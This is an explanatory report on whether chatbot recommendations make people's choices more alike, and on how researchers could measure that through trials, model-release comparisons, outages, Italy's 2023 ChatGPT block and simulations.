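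The losses in their own examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. With two firms and three candidates, the loss was about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when firms choose their advisers selfishly, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement, however many firms and advisers there are. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that advisers are more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They find this limit reassuring, though a loss of nearly half would be serious.

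The model also assumes that only one firm can hire each person. If two customers were choosing films instead, and a film took Mei's place, both could watch it. The algorithm would then give each of them a 70% chance of choosing it, instead of 60% with separate advisers. Its only disadvantage would be that both would miss the film 30% of the time, compared with 16% with separate advisers. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is therefore a reason to worry about chatbot advice on supervisors, flats or jobs, but much less about advice on films or software.

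### Models that learn from choices they shaped

Developers train new language models on text that people wrote with help from older ones, and chatbots search a web that contains such text. According to the lock-in argument, this loop could make an early favourite permanent, whether or not it was the best option.

Thejaswi and colleagues built a mathematical model of writing style in which each author has a fixed preferred style but moves part of the way toward the style of a shared language model. If everyone moves 60% of the way, the difference between any two authors' styles shrinks to 40% of the difference between their preferred styles.

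Under the theorem, if all authors conform equally, retraining the language model on their new writing changes the style they gather around but leaves them 40% as far apart. Their own preferences keep them from moving closer. If they came to prefer the language model's style, nothing in the theorem's setup would stop them from growing more alike.

Personalisation preserves more variety in this model. If each author has a personal model that learns half from that author's writing and half from everyone's, the authors stay 57% as far apart as they would like.

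The researchers then let authors choose how much to conform, weighing readability against keeping their own style and standing out from others. If authors give readability three times the weight of each other goal, each moves two-thirds of the way to the language model's style, though halfway would be best for the group. They conform too much because each ignores how much their own distinctiveness helps others stand out. If nobody cares about standing out, conforming does no harm. These results are theorems illustrated with simulated authors, and the researchers did not fit their mathematical model to real writing. It also doesn't cover choices of products or projects, though a similar pull could apply to them.

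Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied beliefs and combined a theorem, a simulation and real conversations. In the theorem, users tell an AI system what they believe, and it combines their views and reports the result. The users take this as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The group settles on a false belief when

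**number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1**

Trust here is the weight that one side gives the other's belief, where 1 means as much weight as its own. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 on both sides, the product (100 × 0.1 × 0.1) is exactly 1. With any more trust, the group ends up with a wrong belief, even though everyone keeps gathering accurate evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so the threshold may be harder to pass than it looks.

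In one simulation, 100 copies of a small language model consulted an authority about four contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies' opinions moved toward one extreme on all four. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about people.

The real conversations came from about 838,000 chats on a site that offered access to ChatGPT. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed down, but only two were statistically significant.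 The researchers aren't sure what caused the drops. The messages also show what people wrote about rather than what they chose.

#### Recommendations that feed on themselves

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran the simulation closest to everyday recommendations. They work for Graphite, which has a tool for tracking prompts. They gave a model web pages about a question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and collected ten answers. In one version, they had the model expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and repeated the process.

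After five rounds, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, no longer appeared, while xQc had gone from half the answers to all of them. When the researchers ran the same question again, the answers settled on different streamers, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

About 80% of the 1,528 simulations ended with essentially identical answers. In a more realistic version, where the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, roughly three-quarters of the questions about the best products, people or places still ended that way. But nobody else published anything new during these simulations, whereas on the real web new reviews and newcomers could interrupt the loop.

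There is already evidence for part of the loop, because ChatGPT cites pages that appear to be AI-written. Druck and Smith ran a commercial detector on the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions. It classified 39% of them as at least partly AI-written in January 2026 and 43% in June. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's earlier answers were the source of those pages.

People may also slow the process down. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while groups that included people balanced creativity and variety better. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) suggests that the loop might even make chatbots less alike if people with different politics chose different chatbots and developers trained each one on its own users' ratings.

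#### Two meanings of knowledge collapse

Researchers use "knowledge collapse" in two ways. *Narrowing the Horizon* follows Peterson in using it to mean a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which the problem is that people stop producing knowledge. As AI advice improves, people put in less effort of their own, so they add less to the knowledge everyone shares. If they cut back readily enough and the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, shared knowledge eventually vanishes. In the model, more accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off, while better ways of pooling human knowledge always help.

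This result is theoretical, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) identifies its main weakness, which is that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort when advice improves. Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure this. Their model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend, according to the critique.

A related model gives a reason to keep several specialised advisers. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that systems trained on local or topic-specific information improved learning in every setting they considered. Replacing those systems with one global system made people worse at learning about at least one thing.

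### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes powerful AI models as "a new kind of force in the world" and says their creators can help them embody the best in humanity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

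A chatbot with no agenda can still give a million people the same advice. It may recommend the budgeting program it rates highest, give its real reasons and leave the decision to each user. The pattern is visible only when someone counts recommendations across many conversations, which developers are in the best position to do.

### Ways to get more varied answers

One method is to ask the model for several options with a probability for each, then have software pick one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model gives four budgeting programs probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the software picks separately for each user, the effective number of options is 3.3, compared with 1 if everyone gets the most probable one.

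How much users lose from more varied recommendations depends on how much worse the other options are. If the four programs would score 9, 8, 7 and 5 out of 10 for a typical user, variety lowers the average score from 9 to 7.9. If the programs are about equally good, users lose almost nothing. These numbers are invented, and a real model's probabilities might not reflect how well each program suits people. Users also have little reason to accept a worse option for the sake of variety. As Hedden and Raghavan point out, nobody wants to buy a car that is probably second-best so that later customers can learn from it.

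Simpler requests often restore less variety. Sourati and colleagues cite research showing that increasing a model's randomness isn't enough, and asking for an unusual answer, as Parikh did, can just replace one common answer with another. Assigning the model different characters worked better in the story experiment.

Developers can also change post-training. Sourati and colleagues describe some methods that train a model to match a range of good answers, and others that adjust the rewards to preserve variety. They warn that such methods may change the wording more than the ideas, and that the original training data still limits what a model produces. The methods might also lower quality, because the training that reduced variety in Karouzos and colleagues' study also raised the scores an automated judge gave to stories. A useful method would have to keep most of that improvement while losing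 less variety.

A chatbot that first asks what users need can make its recommendations both more varied and more suitable. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a simple budgeting program and 40 need one that handles several currencies. A single recommendation suits at most 60 of them. By asking one question about currencies, the chatbot can recommend a suitable program to all 100, and the effective number of options rises from 1 to 1.9.

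The question takes time, and some people will want an answer straight away. Personalised advice can also narrow the range of what each person chooses. And the model has to make good use of the user's reply, which the chatbots in the Dutch audit often failed to do.

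## How to measure the effect on people's choices

A developer that tries one of these fixes can audit its chatbot by sending it a thousand questions and see within hours whether the answers have become more varied. It takes longer to find out whether people's choices have become more varied, because the audit doesn't measure exposure (who asked, and which recommendation each person saw), uptake (whether they followed it) or the counterfactual (what they would have chosen without it).

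Suppose 1,000 people choose a budgeting program, and an audit finds that a chatbot recommends the same one 90% of the time. If 200 of those people asked the chatbot, about 180 saw that recommendation. If 90 of them followed it, but 60 of those would have picked the program anyway, the advice changed 30 of the 1,000 choices. The audit measures only the 90% recommendation rate, so the other figures have to come from other data.

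### Giving some people access and not others

The most reliable way to estimate what people would choose without a chatbot is to decide at random who can use one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is practical, though it studied people's social lives. The study recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. One group had to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the comparison group for one day, while the study's software blocked more than thirty assistants. Giving the comparison group a day without AI made the two groups' experiences more alike and helped keep their dropout rates similar.

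The people who went without for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others. Researchers could use the same procedure to study how similar people's choices are, by having everyone make the same kind of choice during those two weeks. They might give each participant a voucher for two books, so that the choices are real.

For each pair of people in the same group, the researchers would score the overlap between the two lists as Pitenin did for restaurants in Bali (shared titles divided by distinct titles). Here is an invented result with four people in each group and letters for the books:

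| With a chatbot | Without a chatbot |
|---|---|
| A, B | A, B |
| A, B | A, C |
| A, C | D, E |
| A, D | F, G |
| **Average overlap: 0.44** | **Average overlap: 0.06** |

Each group of four people has six pairs. In the group with a chatbot, one pair has identical lists (1.0) and the other five pairs each share one book out of three (0.33), so the average is 0.44. In the group without one, only one pair shares a book, so the average is 0.33 ÷ 6, or 0.06. The estimated effect of the chatbot is the difference between the unrounded averages, 0.39.

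Most trials would miss this because they compare averages of individual measurements, such as loneliness scores. In the example, everyone chose two books, and the books' average length, price and rating could be the same in both groups, as could the number of genres per person. None of these averages shows how similar people's choices are, because measuring similarity requires comparing pairs of people. Researchers would know to count book A's readers (four against two) only if they already knew that the chatbot favoured it.

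Counting pairs makes the sample look larger than it is. A group of 300 people contains 44,850 pairs, but each person appears in 299 of them, so one unusual person affects many pairs. A simple remedy is to shuffle the group labels at random several thousand times and recalculate the difference between groups each time. If shuffled labels rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

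Contact between the groups is harder to deal with. If someone with a chatbot tells a friend without one about book A, the friend's list also moves toward the chatbot's recommendations. The gap between the groups then shrinks, even though the chatbot has influenced more people. Zhao and colleagues asked the people who had gone without AI how their social lives had changed, and 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some of the people they turned to presumably asked ChatGPT.

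Researchers can limit the problem by assigning everyone in an office or school to the same group. They should then compare people from different offices, since colleagues copy one another with or without a chatbot. This design takes many more participants than assigning people individually.

Even a well-run trial of this kind would cover only some users and some choices. It would leave out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those may be the people who rely on it most. It could also miss purchases that people can postpone, since someone who needs a new laptop can wait until the two weeks are over. Long-standing users would still remember what the chatbot recommended before it was blocked, so a trial with them could understate the effect.

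### When a new release changes its favourite

Developers sometimes change a model's advice for everyone on a known date, as when Claude switched from recommending Prisma to recommending Drizzle. Researchers can then measure the effect without controlling who has access to the model.

To use such a switch, researchers would collect public software projects that people started in the months before and after the release. They would separate the projects built with the model from the rest, and count how many in each group used the newly favoured tool. With invented numbers for a tool called B:

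| | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects built with the model | 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| Other projects | 30% | 33% | +3 points |

The other projects show how much B might have grown without the new advice. Subtracting their 3 points from 18 gives an estimated effect of 15 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Auditing the old and new releases would also let researchers estimate uptake. If the old release recommended B 20% of the time and the new one 80%, a 60-point change in recommendations produced a 15-point change in projects. About a quarter of the changed recommendations therefore ended up in what people built.

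The method assumes that B would have grown equally in both groups if the model hadn't changed, but there is good reason to doubt this. Models learn from what programmers write, so a new release may favour B because B was already becoming more popular. If programmers who use the latest assistants also try new tools early, B would have kept growing faster in their projects whatever the model recommended.

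The two groups can have equal shares just before the release and still be on different trends. Suppose that in the previous three months B's share had risen from 18% to 30% in projects built with the model and from 27% to 30% in the others. B was then already gaining 9 points more per quarter in the first group. If that continued, only about 6 of the 15 points could be attributed to the release.

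Timing can help separate the two explanations. A tool that is catching on usually gains users gradually, whereas a new default takes effect when the model is released, so a jump within days would suggest that the model caused it. The evidence would be stronger if several companies' assistants switched to B in different months and B's use jumped among each assistant's users at the matching time. The best test would be a switch to a tool that had been losing users, because the existing trend would predict a further decline.

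Several other things could distort the estimate:

- Many people who use an assistant leave no sign of it in the project, so some assisted projects end up among the "others" and make the effect look smaller.
- A new release may attract different users, who would have chosen B anyway.
- The company behind B may bring out a major new version or start a marketing campaign in the same month.
- Researchers who notice a tool's sudden growth and then look for a release to explain it will find some matches by chance. They should choose the tools from an audit before they look at the projects.

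The data also have to be complete around the date of the switch. Qiu and colleagues used model releases to study the variety of concepts in people's messages. They had a year of conversations from 167,062 users, but the GPT-4 records had a four-month gap.

### Outages

An unexpected outage also takes a chatbot away from people who didn't choose to give it up. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to test whether small investors trade more alike when ChatGPT is working. The outages lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours, and all overlapped with US stock market trading hours.

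The study compares each five-minute interval during a ChatGPT outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Across 2,340 stocks, small investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages, which suggests some of them were using ChatGPT to decide what to trade.

The study had no records of individual accounts, so it looked for similarity in the market as a whole. One measure is the share of variation across stocks that comes from their single strongest common movement. A higher share means that stocks are moving together more.

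| What moves together | ChatGPT working | During outages |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices within an industry | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Share prices across the market | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Small investors' balance of buying and selling, within an industry | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Small investors' balance of buying and selling, across the market | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last isn't. Outages also had no clear effect on how one-sided small investors' trading was in a given stock. The balance of buying and selling is the study's closest measure of people's choices, and it changed much less than prices did. Prices also reflect the trades of professionals, who lost access to ChatGPT at the same time.

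Some of the effects look too large for the proposed cause. The part of price swings that comes from the market as a whole fell by 27.5% during outages, though small investors made only about 6% fewer trades. The known causes of the outages, such as software bugs and power failures, had nothing to do with the stock market, and rerunning the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier showed no significant drop in trading. But with only 21 outages, a few unusually calm days could still affect the results. The study is suggestive evidence that ChatGPT makes investors act more alike. Account records would make that evidence much stronger, and Xiaoxue He acknowledges that without them the study can't directly link a person's use of ChatGPT to their trades.

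If investors switched to another chatbot during the outages, the estimates would be too low. They could also be too low if trading took time to respond. Singapore Management University describes another study of outages in which trading volume didn't fall at once, but declined markedly after about 30 minutes. Researchers who studied only very short outages might miss the effect.

Researchers can also use outages to study ChatGPT's effects on schoolwork. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) counted how many seconds of each outage fell between a student's first and last attempts at a question. Students couldn't control the outages, so the study could use them to estimate how relying on ChatGPT affected grades. The same records might show whether students' answers became less alike when ChatGPT was down.

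Using ChatGPT outages to measure its effect suits decisions that people make within minutes. A trader may act before service returns, but someone choosing a database or a holiday can wait until the outage ends.

### Italy's block in 2023

A longer interruption began in Italy on 1 April 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Researchers have since compared Italians with people in countries where ChatGPT stayed available, but they have mostly measured how much people produced.

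*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts used AI less during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) studied the number of hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, with Germany and France for comparison.

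None of these outcomes shows whether people's choices became less alike. Two analysts can both write fewer forecasts and still predict the same earnings. The closest result may come from a study by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov, cited by Xiaoxue He, that used investors' account records. During the block, the investments within each person's portfolio moved together more, and the portfolios' value swung more. Each person seems to have diversified less well without ChatGPT, but this doesn't show whether different investors bought the same shares.

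Many Italians also bypassed the block. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day, and more people used Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. *Beyond Code*, which compared Italy with France and Portugal, explains that such workarounds make the estimated effect smaller. Suppose the block changed choices by 10 points among people who obeyed it, but 40% of users kept their access. The average change across all users would be only 6 points.

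The block also applied only to ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that relied on OpenAI's models, kept working. A programmer who switched from ChatGPT to Copilot might have received much the same suggestions.

Researchers could still use GitHub records to test whether the overlap among Italian programmers' new libraries fell in April 2023 compared with the months before, relative to the change among French programmers. However, the result would apply to a chatbot that gave advice in a separate window, not to an agent that installs the tool itself. Four weeks is also a short time to observe new projects.

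### Asking newcomers how they arrived

To find out whether chatbots send it customers or donors, a company or charity can start with its own records. When someone clicks a link in a chatbot's answer, the browser often identifies the site they came from. The organization can record these visits in a referral log and count them.

A referral log misses people who read a name in an answer and later search for it, and people who follow a link from an app that doesn't pass on referral information. It may also miss agents that buy or install something without opening the website. Like Soundslice's error logs, it leaves out people who ignored the recommendation, so it can't show on its own what share of people followed it.

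A question on the sign-up form, such as "How did you hear about us?", can identify some people the log misses. But people forget, skip the question or name the last thing they remember.

The click log and the sign-up form are more useful together. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for a service in a month. The log shows that 60 of them clicked a link in a chatbot's answer, and 45 of those 60 also mention a chatbot on the form. So the form identifies about 75% of the people known to have come from a chatbot. If 90 people mention a chatbot in total, the number who came from one is probably closer to 90 ÷ 0.75, or 120. This assumes that nobody mentions a chatbot by mistake and, optimistically, that people who didn't click a link remember the chatbot equally well.

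Some of the 120 customers would have found the service through a search engine or a friend, so even an accurate count overstates how many it gained from chatbots. One organisation's records also can't show whether choices are becoming more concentrated, because its rivals may be gaining just as many customers from chatbots. Researchers would need the same figures from most of the organisations that people choose between.

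### Simulated users

Simulations avoid the problem of the missing counterfactual, because researchers can run the same users with and without recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, did this for ordinary recommender systems rather than chatbots. They started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. The simulation then covers two years:

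1. On each simulated day, users choose as many items as the real people did on that day.
2. For each choice, there is a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, that the user takes one of the system's top 20 recommendations.
3. Otherwise the user picks from a pool in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own favourites and 20% are new to them.
4. At the end of each month, the system retrains on the choices made so far, so its recommendations come to reflect choices that it influenced.

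The adoption rate corresponds to *a* in the share formula. Barlacchi and colleagues ran the simulation with rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and with eight recommender systems.

They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when every item has an equal share and close to 1 when one item has nearly everything. They calculated it for each person's own choices and for all choices together, and also measured the overlap between pairs of users. At the end of the two years, the three measures gave different answers:

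| As the adoption rate rises | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's choices | Little change, more even with some systems | Much more even |
| All choices together | More concentrated | Little change |
| Overlap between pairs of users | More than doubled with three of the systems | Rose by at most about 15% |

On Amazon, recommendations could therefore spread each customer's purchases more evenly while drawing customers toward the same products. Earlier researchers called this combination the diversity paradox. The effect also depended on the recommendation system. Under the system that concentrated Amazon purchases most, the coefficient for all choices combined rose from 0.71 to 0.95. A system that recommends items similar to a user's past purchases also led some buyers to less popular items.

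Barlacchi and colleagues then followed the simulated users over time and found that each user's choices became less even at every adoption rate. They conclude that the gain in individual variety is "illusory". That conclusion is too strong, because choices narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. The recommendations therefore can't be the whole cause, and the simulated users' habit of returning to their own favourites may account for much of the narrowing.

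Comparing the first month with the last measures how people changed, whatever the cause. To find the effect of recommendations, researchers should compare users who follow them with users who don't in the same month. By that comparison, recommendations made individual users' listening on Last.fm more even.

More even choices aren't always more varied in the ordinary sense, however. The individual Gini coefficient ignores everything that a person has never bought. Suppose Lena buys coffee five times and tea five times, while Omar buys coffee seven times and tea, bread and cheese once each:

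| Measure | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Different items | 2 | 4 |
| Effective number of items | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.45 |

Omar chose more distinct items than Lena, but the two are nearly equal by effective number, and Lena's choices are far more even by the Gini coefficient. Measures also disagreed in the simulation, where one system made people's listening on Last.fm more even but brought almost no new listeners to any artist, because people only divided their time differently among artists they already played. Researchers should therefore decide which kind of variety they care about before they see the results, and report more than one measure.

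A simulation of chatbots would need different inputs. Audits could supply the recommendations, but researchers would have to study real people to measure how often they follow recommendations and how they choose on their own. Until then, a simulation can show what would happen if people followed a given share of recommendations, but not what share is realistic.

### A study that a developer could run

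Coding assistants are a good place to start, because a project's files show which tool people kept. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could invite users to join a trial. When a participant starts a project and asks for, say, a database library without naming one, the software would first list the libraries that meet the project's needs. What happens next would depend on the participant's group:

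- **Default group:** the assistant installs its usual choice.
- **Random group:** the assistant installs a library drawn at random from the suitable ones.
- **List group:** the assistant shows the suitable libraries in random order, and the participant chooses.

Everyone could overrule the assistant at any time. The company would assign whole workplaces to a group, so that colleagues don't pass recommendations from one group to another. It would leave out choices where a second-best tool could do harm, such as encryption. It would then measure which library each project still uses after 30 and 90 days.

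Comparing the default group with the random group would show how much a uniform recommendation concentrates what people use. The division from the earlier example would also give the uptake. The list group comes closest to showing what people would choose without an assistant, but someone working alone might have thought of only two libraries or asked a colleague. A smaller group that agreed to work without any assistant for a few weeks, as in the loneliness trial, would help show what people choose on their own.

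The trial would need about 1,600 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in a library's share when that share is near 50%. It would need more if many projects came from the same workplaces, but enough users of a popular assistant would probably volunteer.

#### What the company would release

Outside researchers could do most of the analysis with weekly counts for each kind of tool, model version and group:

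- how many people asked without naming a product
- how often the assistant recommended or installed each tool
- how many people accepted, replaced or removed it
- how many projects still used it after 30 and 90 days

The company should also publish the first two counts for all its users, so that researchers can check whether the volunteers are typical. It should publish the exact date of every change to the model or its standing instructions, and keep old versions available for audits. This would make the studies of new releases much easier, even if the company never ran the trial.

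Nobody outside the company would need to see an individual's choices. When each project uses one library, the chance that two projects picked at random match is almost exactly the sum of the libraries' squared shares, which equals one divided by the effective number of options. If three libraries have 70%, 20% and 10% of projects, the sum is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so about 54% of pairs match and the effective number is about 1.9. To compare whole sets of tools, the company could calculate the average overlap itself and release only the result.

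#### Protecting privacy

The company could classify requests automatically, without anyone reading them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes roughly 36 million such classifications of more than 3 million conversations. It also reports a separate 28-day trial in which researchers could compare 981 participants' conversations with their survey answers. The coding study could similarly collect automatic counts for everyone and detailed records only from people who had agreed to share them. Researchers could also use the detailed records to measure how often the automatic classification is wrong.

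Small counts can still identify people. If only one firm asked for an unusual tool in a given week, a rival might guess which firm it was. The company could merge any count of fewer than 100 people into a broader category and add a small random number, positive or negative, to each remaining count. A change of ten hardly affects a count of 5,000, but makes it hard to tell whether a particular person is included. Once the 90-day count was complete, the company could delete the record of who was in which group.

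Researchers also need to account for automated traffic, because one program that sends the same request thousands of times would look like thousands of people who want the same thing. Qiu and colleagues removed from their data 97,809 conversations that shared opening text. Counting people rather than requests would partly solve this problem.

The company would also be studying its own product and might prefer to find no effect, so an outside team should publish the analysis plan in advance, carry out the random assignment and receive the counts when the company does. Anyone can already learn from an audit which tools an assistant favours, though companies may object that the counts would reveal this. The counts would also show how often people keep what the assistant chose, which would be new information.
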